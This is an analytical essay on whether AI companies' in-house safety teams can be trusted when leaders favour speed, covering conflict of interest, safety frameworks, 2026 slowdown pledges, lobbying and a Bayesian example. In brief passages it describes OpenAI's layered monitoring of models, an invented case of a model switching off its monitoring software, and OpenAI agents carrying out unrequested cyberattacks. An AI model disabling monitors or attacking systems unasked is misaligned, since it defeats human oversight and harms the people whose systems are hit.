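# Whether an AI developer's internal safety research can be trusted when its leaders argue for scale and speed

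## What is a safety team inside an AI company, and what does trusting its work involve?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Each has a safety team that studies the dangers of the company's own models, tests for them and tries to reduce them. The team asks, for instance, whether a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, whether it could break into well-defended computer networks, and whether it sometimes deceives the people who run it. The team can investigate these questions before the model is released to the public, but its employer profits from selling the model, and usually profits more the sooner it can sell.

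A company's "safety team" may actually be several departments. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. In its first framework, OpenAI assigned a team called Preparedness to run evaluations and forecast risks, and had it draw on other groups for security, policy and further research. Companies change how they divide this work, and outsiders cannot always tell how. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded Preparedness in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

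OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) divides the company's safeguards into alignment, security and monitoring. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend and respond to human oversight. Security means limiting what the model can reach, for example by running its code in an isolated environment. Monitoring means watching for trouble while the model works. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

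### What safety teams produce

Some of a safety team's output is ordinary published science. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better ways to use human judgements in training, and another 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can understand.

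Other results concern one particular model and are reported in its system card, the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. The company's safety framework sets out what must happen after a bad result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still in development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold, in cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems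 without a person guiding each step.

A risk report is a company's periodic written argument about how much danger its models pose. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and publishes system cards with individual releases. In each risk report, Anthropic describes how a catastrophe could happen, the evidence from testing, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described in that report, a conclusion that rests on far more judgement than a test score does.

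Safety teams also advise on whether to train or release a model, though outsiders never see most of this advice. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who run the tests don't make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend deploying a model, running more tests or adding stronger protections, and leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions and, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025), can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for training and release.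 The board normally hears of the decision afterwards. It must approve in advance only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose dangers anyway.

### Conflict of interest

Employees who assess their own employer's product have a conflict of interest. The term describes their circumstances, though people often hear it as an accusation. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out the standard definition in 1993, in medical ethics. *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) restates it as a set of circumstances that people reasonably believe to create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, which for a safety team is an accurate account of a model's dangers. The secondary interest is usually money, though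 Thompson also mentions career advancement, recognition and favours to friends. Wanting these things is legitimate, but they become objectionable when they outweigh the purpose of the work in a professional decision.

A conflict of interest exists whether or not it has distorted anyone's judgement, and even the most scrupulous researcher can have one. It differs from fraud, in which a researcher knowingly reports something false, from incompetence, in which the researcher lacks the skill to run the test properly, and from honest error, in which a competent person makes a mistake in good faith. All three can occur when the researcher has no stake in the result. Thompson holds that when a secondary interest prevails, the matter is no longer merely a conflict of interest but a different offence, such as negligence, scientific misconduct or dishonesty.

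Much of the worry about safety teams is about bias that researchers may not notice in themselves, rather than misconduct. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, cite medical studies in which physicians reported that financial incentives did not sway them, but researchers found a measurable effect. If the same holds for people who test AI models, a safety researcher's sincere assurance of independence is weak evidence of it.

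Thompson argues that most people affected by a decision cannot judge the research results themselves, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Thompson is responding to the common objection that readers should judge the results and ignore the finances. The argument seems especially relevant to a model that nobody outside the company has been able to test.

Most of these researchers come from machine learning, a field where papers have rarely declared such interests. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three major conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in three of them. Readers can learn an author's employer from the company name at the top of a paper, but not whether the author owns shares.

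Thompson says the severity of a conflict depends on how likely the secondary interest is to sway a decision and how much harm would follow. The likelihood rises with the size of the gain relative to normal income, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the professional's discretion. A salaried employee who owns shares in the company has about as close a relationship with it as anyone can. Safety researchers also have wide discretion, because few of their tests have settled standards. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like".

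### The interests at work

The sums are much larger than in the medical cases Thompson had in mind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. That is about $5.6 billion a month, so a delay that lost even a small fraction of sales would be expensive. Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which the company can hardly meet without continued growth.

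Employees who own shares in their company have a financial stake in its safety research. A researcher who finds something alarming may lose money, and so may their colleagues. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a June 2026 news story, reports that some Anthropic staff had already sold part of their holdings privately before the company went public. Anthropic's stock market listing that November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for its own listing in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

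Competition adds to the pressure, since a developer that stops to investigate a problem may see a competitor release first. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety goals can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and can run "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Safety work also uses computing power that a company could otherwise use for research or customers. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If a company's leaders have publicly argued for building quickly, their conviction may also sway judgement.

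Some of these interests favour safety. Delaney and colleagues describe three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research: a good reputation attracts customers and staff, regulators may demand the work, and some of it improves the product. For example, training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made models more helpful. A stock market listing can also make a company disclose unwelcome information. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The commercial incentive for safety is probably strongest where a danger would soon embarrass the company, and weaker where the harm is remote or would fall on other people.

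The tension is part of Anthropic's legal form. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, the company says it is a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The law leaves the company responsible for balancing these interests itself.

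### Why the research happens inside companies at all

It would be simpler if people with no stake did all of this work, but the main obstacle is access. Users of a finished product see its answers, whereas OpenAI's detectors read a model's internal activity while it is still in training, and its staff can change the training in response. OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026 that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, more than three weeks before it confirmed the finding and described the safeguards for release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI began inviting outside assessors in, under protocols that provided for a secure environment on its own premises. A developer has decent reasons to be this cautious, because a thief who copied a model could use it without any safeguards.

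Computing power matters for similar reasons. Running a frontier model through thousands of trials is expensive, and retraining it to see whether a remedy works costs far more. But Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without the largest models, and suggest that universities may be particularly well suited to that work.

Developers also have the staff who built the training process and know best where it might go wrong. Companies often get to a subject early, too. Hagendorff and Meding found that industry researchers published on fashionable machine learning topics about two years before academics did, on average. Thompson allows for this kind of case. A scientist who discovered a new treatment and holds the patent on it has a plain conflict of interest, yet may have to help design the clinical trial if the results are to be valid. But Thompson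 insists on sustained and independent oversight of the scientist's role, because without it the conflict is being permitted rather than managed.

Anthropic presents its place at the frontier as necessary for its safety research. It argues in its policy that if one careful developer paused while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument may well be right, but a company that cared only about revenue would also have every reason to make it, so outsiders can infer little about Anthropic's motives from it.

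### Three questions about trust

People who ask whether they can trust a safety team may want to know whether a finding it reported is true. This is the easiest thing to check, at least in principle, because someone with access to the same model can rerun the test.

Readers may instead want to know whether the published findings represent everything the team found. Repeating the published tests can't settle this, because every result could hold up while a worrying one goes unpublished. A gap doesn't prove that anyone is hiding something, either. Delaney and colleagues list legitimate reasons for not publishing, including that attackers could learn how to defeat a safeguard, that competitors could use the work to improve their own models, or that nobody had time to write a paper. Outsiders can't distinguish these reasons from a wish to bury bad news. Anthropic promises to disclose the existence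 of each redaction in its public risk reports and to try to justify it briefly. Readers can then see where a passage is missing, but not whether a study was left out of the report entirely.

The remaining question is whether the safety team's findings change what the company does. Answering it takes evidence about decisions, preferably ones in which the company gave something up. For example, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

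A company's safety research can be trustworthy in some respects and not in others. In an invented example, a developer runs ten tests of whether its new model tries to switch off the software that monitors it. In eight of them the model never does, and in the other two it does so about once in fifty runs. The company reports the eight clean tests in its system card, and a university laboratory later repeats them with the same result. Meanwhile, the safety team writes a memo about the other two and persuades the chief executive to retrain the model and launch six weeks late. Every published finding is true, but together they give a false picture of what the team found. The team's findings still changed what the company did. A rival might publish all ten results accurately and launch on the planned date without changing anything.

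## What have AI company leaders said about scale and speed, and have they acted on it?

Leaders of frontier developers have argued for building quickly, for keeping careful companies in the lead and, in 2026, for slowing down. Several have held two of these positions at once. Leaders also decide what happens when a safety team reports a problem, so it matters whether they have acted on what they said.

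### Arguments for building quickly

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a safety argument for speed in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Altman thought it safest for AGI to arrive early and then improve gradually. He argued that if developers pause while computing power accumulates, whoever resumes can train a far stronger model all at once, and everyone else must cope with the sudden jump. Building and releasing models along the way makes each step smaller and lets people learn from it before the next. Altman added that developers might have to slow down together at critical moments, which is consistent with what OpenAI's leaders said three years later.

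Altman's argument is weaker if the developer is adding to the surplus of computing power he wanted to avoid. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company concluded around 2017 that progress came mainly from computing power, and then sought much more of it than it had planned. Buying on that scale encourages chipmakers to expand, which helps create that surplus.

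A more common reason for speed is the good that advanced AI could do. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and looked forward to faster science and higher productivity. He also wanted developers to solve alignment first, and then make superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) cheap and widely available. The next month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal version. If the benefits are this large, delay means that people die who could have been saved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feels this personally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years.

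Others oppose a slowdown because of competition with China. On the day that essay appeared, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, promoted the view that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei partly agrees, and says that democracies can slow down only as much as their companies' lead over China's allows.

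Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most developers the chips they train on, has objected to the warnings. In 2025 Huang said that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Huang also said that developers who want to be safe should work in the open instead of working in private and then asking people to trust the result. That is a fair challenge to any in-house safety team, although Nvidia earns more when developers build faster.

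Pachocki considers defence the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and Pachocki sees a "narrow window" in which defenders can use the best available models to secure critical infrastructure. Later, defenders would need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection. But much of the danger comes from the same race to build smarter models, and every model a company trains for defence could be stolen or misbehave. Pachocki warns against letting the need for defence become "an excuse for recklessness".

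### Building at the frontier to make it safer

Anthropic's founders had another reason for competing, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company at the frontier can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, attract staff through responsible practices that rivals then have to match, and share risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Much of the pressure comes through hiring. When a recruit says they chose Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Amodei denies that "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

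Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another. In a statement about the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Anthropic said that it had published the first policy of its kind in September 2023 and that more than 16 frontier companies had since committed to safety and security plans. Governments had also pressed for those commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so they can't be attributed to Anthropic's example alone.

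Amodei admits that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as an admission that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and drawing its rivals into the race. Mowshowitz thinks the trade is a bad one because Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", especially as Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent from second place. Mowshowitz also has a smaller doubt about the hiring story, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, which may mislead other companies about how much those practices matter to recruits.

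To settle the argument, someone would have to estimate how much sooner dangerous models arrive because Anthropic competes, and how much safer other companies are because of its example. Nobody can observe an industry without Anthropic, so both estimates would be largely guesswork.

OpenAI's leaders have reasoned similarly. Pachocki says the company pursued scale because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence AI's effects. It now directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. When two competitors think they must be at the frontier to do good, each will tend to speed up in response to the other, whatever they intend.

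### The turn in 2026

Amodei was warning about AI's risks well before he called for a slowdown. In January 2026, he set out in *The Adolescence of Technology* to map those risks and "begin making a battle plan" against them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him as saying that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power", in a transition he called "inevitable". By June his emphasis had moved to timing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared governments to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a full day to say hello.

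In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research could push AI's capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would make it possible to slow down later, but the statement committed no company to anything. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. They also said that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

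OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Three days later it published *An Alien Mind*, in which Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and wanted outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce those standards.

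Amodei went further on September 12: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The damage was slight, but he thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

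Amodei thought a pause made little sense when it was first proposed in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is a coherent reason for changing position. But his company was catching up when he opposed a pause and leading when he supported slowing down, so both positions suited it, and we can't tell from his argument alone how much self-interest contributed.

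Rivals responded within hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". He also said that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, as Gupta reported in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

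The companies were under pressure at the time. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) notes that an Anthropic employee had resigned days earlier, accusing industry leaders of "gambling with our lives". Congressional elections were 51 days away, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

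### What the companies did

Musk's record is a reason not to give much weight to a leader's statements alone. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and that July he announced a new company, xAI, to build such models.

In August, before its leaders called for slowing, OpenAI limited work on Astra because of the model's cyber capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power used for other models grew by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that reduction. Those figures imply that the company's total fell by only about 2%. The restriction moved a risky model into more secure environments, as OpenAI intended, but did little to slow the company as a whole.

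OpenAI is still trying to automate its own research. On the day it published Pachocki's essay, it reported that its AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation. In October 2025 Altman set March 2028 as the target for a fully automated AI researcher. Pachocki still lists building one among the company's priorities but says that greatly accelerating research may be the wrong thing for the field as a whole to do. He proposes using the automated researcher to work on alignment and slowing down as needed.

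OpenAI postponed its stock market listing. Altman said in September that the company wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The postponement is more persuasive than a social media post because it delays a large payday for investors and staff. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since Anthropic was by then ahead of it in the market.

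Anthropic went public in November as planned. Less than two weeks later, on November 30, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety and security weren't good enough by January. Anthropic had also held back the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones.

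Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The delay is probably the strongest evidence that Anthropic acted on the September essay, though outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for when training would otherwise have begun. Investors did not seem alarmed, since the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a short delay may cost a company less than its leaders fear.

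Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next. That was already a practical concern, because the outside evaluator METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But in the same essay, Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic's rule also covers only the new model, so its researchers can keep using older ones in the meantime.

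In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) estimated how much delay the promise might add. If today's AI is six generations away from a model that Anthropic could no longer control, six 14-day waits would add 84 days. Häggström chose these assumptions to favour Anthropic, since there may be fewer than six generations left and developers would probably make some progress during each wait. The calculation doesn't account for Anthropic lengthening the waits, which Amodei has said it may do.

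### Lobbying and political money

Leaders who keep building usually say that no company can slow down alone. Anyone who believes this should want rules that bind every company, so leaders' political spending is one way to check whether they believe it.

Federal lobbying by AI companies rose steeply in 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review of official disclosures, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September, 61% more than a year earlier. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, says that in the first half of the year Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Older technology companies still spend more. Google spent about $6.5 million in the same six months, and Meta spent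 $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

The counts of lobbying spending don't fully agree, but the rise over time is clear either way. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. POGO's totals imply that Nvidia spent about $2.9 million that quarter, which would make it very unlikely that Anthropic alone spent more.

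These sums are small for companies of this size. At the rate Anthropic was earning by the third quarter, half a year of its lobbying cost less than half an hour's revenue. A company could afford that whether or not it meant what it said in public, so the side it lobbied for matters much more than the amount. Lobbying disclosures list the bills and issues a company discussed but not the position it took. According to the Norwegian summary, the companies were trying to limit regulation and to influence rules on data centres and advanced models. POGO notes that their positions vary and that some favour more oversight.

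Campaign money is easier to interpret. Much of it goes through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, drew its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the company's investors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs with this backing as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. A rival network, Public First, started some months later and says it supports tighter regulation. Amodei gave it $1 million (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money did not go to elections.

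Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal election records to show that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on a single congressional candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms at more than $180 million, counting super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors.

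Voters may not have noticed that the money behind some campaign ads was connected to AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found one ad praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

At OpenAI, Pachocki wants "widely mandated safety bars", while Brockman has helped fund a campaign against state AI rules. These positions are compatible if Brockman objects only to rules that differ from state to state. Brockman also donated as an individual, and most of the spending came before September. Sledge found that the AI super PACs spent much less on the general election than on the primaries, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested general election races. But observers told Sledge that this was because AI had become unpopular, so the drop is weak evidence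 of a change in views.

Anthropic's political spending matches its leaders' statements more closely, since Amodei and the company have funded a campaign for regulation that would bind Anthropic too. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would broadly prevent states from going further. Critics reply that a company can support regulation in general while weakening particular bills. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic of lobbying "to kill and water down" regulation that employees of all the major AI companies supported. The post is openly hostile, but answering its charge would require comparing Anthropic's private requests to legislators with its public statements, and spending totals don't show what those requests were.

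### Who should set the pace

Some critics think that leaders' support for regulation is self-interested. In 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted to shape rules in its own favour, and Amodei rejected the charge, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. After the September essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's later delay meets part of that challenge, but Sacks also argues that slowing down helps China, so a company that slowed down could be criticised for helping China instead.

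Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would require rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also argues that Anthropic can revise the proposals whenever they get in its way, and observed that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks government should set and enforce the rules, because an industry that shapes its own regulation will bend it towards profit even if its leaders mean well.

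The point about advantage is weaker than Karpf's point about revision. A company that already follows a good practice will nearly always gain when the law requires it of everyone, and that gain doesn't make the practice worse. But Anthropic itself set the length of its delay and its waiting period, and neither promise prevents it from shortening them.

The companies' main reply is the argument in Anthropic's scaling policy that a developer that slows down alone lets others take the lead. Amodei applies this to China as well as to domestic rivals. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The argument does help explain the 14-day wait. If American companies are only a few months apart, a company that waited 60 to 90 days after each new model would soon lose most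 of its lead to rivals that did not wait.

Häggström rejects this reasoning, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do. The disagreement depends on what would happen if one company stopped. If its rivals carried on, the danger might hardly fall, and the most careful developer would have lost its influence. But stopping could do more than any number of short delays if it alarmed governments into acting.

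Anthropic's six-week delay shows a leading company can slow down alone, at least to some extent. Anthropic's leaders have said they will extend the delay if the company isn't ready in January, and Pachocki has said OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Because Anthropic has given a date, outsiders will soon be able to see whether training starts on time, but they won't be able to see whether it should have started then.

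## Does a leader's support for speed make the company's safety findings less believable?

When a company's leaders want to build quickly, they are hoping to hear from their safety team that the new model is safe. Many readers trust such a report less for that reason. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders who want speed control safety researchers' budgets, promotions and freedom to publish.
2. Researchers respond to that control, whether or not they notice it.
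3. Therefore a company's safety team will report reassuring findings more often than the facts warrant.

### Do leaders influence the results?

The first premise is largely true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, warns of pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early so it can launch on time. Outsiders may find a narrower scope harder to notice than an early approval, because every result the team reports can still be correct.

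The pressure on safety researchers comes more from the company's commercial incentives than from its leaders' opinions. A company usually earns more by launching sooner, whatever its chief executive has written about the pace of AI. A leader's enthusiasm for speed mainly gives employees a hint about which results will be welcome, and gives outsiders a reason to expect that close calls will go in favour of launching. Anthropic's chief executive calls for slowing down, but the company still has to keep growing to pay for its computing power.

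The second premise is harder to judge, because some researchers have been willing to embarrass their employers. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising highly capable models, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried.

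Anthropic was about two months from selling shares to the public, so an employee eager to please would hardly have written this. But OpenAI's chief scientist had published a similar warning two days earlier, and Amodei called for a slowdown four days later, so the researchers may not have displeased anyone who mattered to their careers. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was "trying its best". These were general opinions about the future of AI, so we can't infer from them how a researcher would treat an ambiguous test result a week before a launch.

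Safety researchers have their own motives. Many chose the job because they fear what AI could do, and some have given up a lot of money over it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. These cases show that leaders can't always buy agreement. However, researchers who resign in protest can no longer run the company's safety tests. Because those who disagree most are the most likely to leave, a team can drift towards its leaders' view even if no one changes their mind.

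Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A safety team may get more staff and attention when it finds something alarming, and a researcher who knows that outsiders suspect a whitewash may report bad results more readily to prove them wrong. Studies of sponsored research in other industries give some reason to expect a bias towards the sponsor, but nobody has measured how large it is in AI safety research.

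Some defenders of the companies say the whole argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. They are right about findings that others can reproduce. If a safety team publishes a method for reading a model's internal activity, and a university group gets the same result on another model, it matters very little who employs the first team or what their leader thinks about speed. But many findings, such as a risk report's judgement that the remaining danger is low, rest on tests that outsiders can't run. Readers who have only the team's word for a result have to consider how reliable the team is and whether it has something to gain, so the leader's attitude matters a good deal.

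### How much less should readers believe?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can show how much difference a slanted team would make. In this case the rule is:

P(dangerous, given a "safe" verdict) = P("safe" verdict, given dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ P("safe" verdict)

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models are dangerous and the other 800 are safe. An impartial team calls 95% of the safe models safe, but it also calls 10% of the dangerous ones safe. A team slanted toward finding models safe calls 99% of the safe models and 60% of the dangerous ones safe.

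| | Impartial team | Slanted team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models called safe | 760 of 800 | 792 of 800 |
| Dangerous models called safe | 20 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Chance of danger after "safe" | 2.6% | 13.2% |
| Chance of danger after "dangerous" | 81.8% | 90.9% |

The impartial team approves 780 models, of which 20 (2.6%) are dangerous. The slanted team approves 912, of which 120 (13.2%) are dangerous. A model approved by the slanted team is therefore about five times as likely to be dangerous, but the team's approval is still some evidence of safety, because the chance of danger was 20% before testing. A reader who thinks the team is equally likely to be impartial or slanted should put the chance that an approved model is dangerous at about 8.3%.

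The slanted team is more believable than the impartial team when it calls a model dangerous. It raises the alarm over only 8 of the safe models, while the impartial team does so over 40. This is why courts and historians give extra weight to an admission against interest, a statement that harms the party making it. But the slanted team also raises the alarm much less often, and it stays quiet about 120 of the 200 dangerous models. Readers who act only on its warnings will therefore miss most of the dangerous models.

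The figures are invented, and the result depends mostly on what share of dangerous models the slanted team approves. If it approved 20% of them instead of 60%, the chance that a model it called "safe" was actually dangerous would be only 4.8%. People who disagree about whether to trust a company's safety team are often disagreeing about this approval rate, which no outsider has been able to measure.

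If an impartial team also approves a model that the slanted team has approved, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 13.2% to about 1.6%, as long as the two teams' mistakes are unrelated. Their mistakes may well be related if the impartial team uses tests that the company designed.

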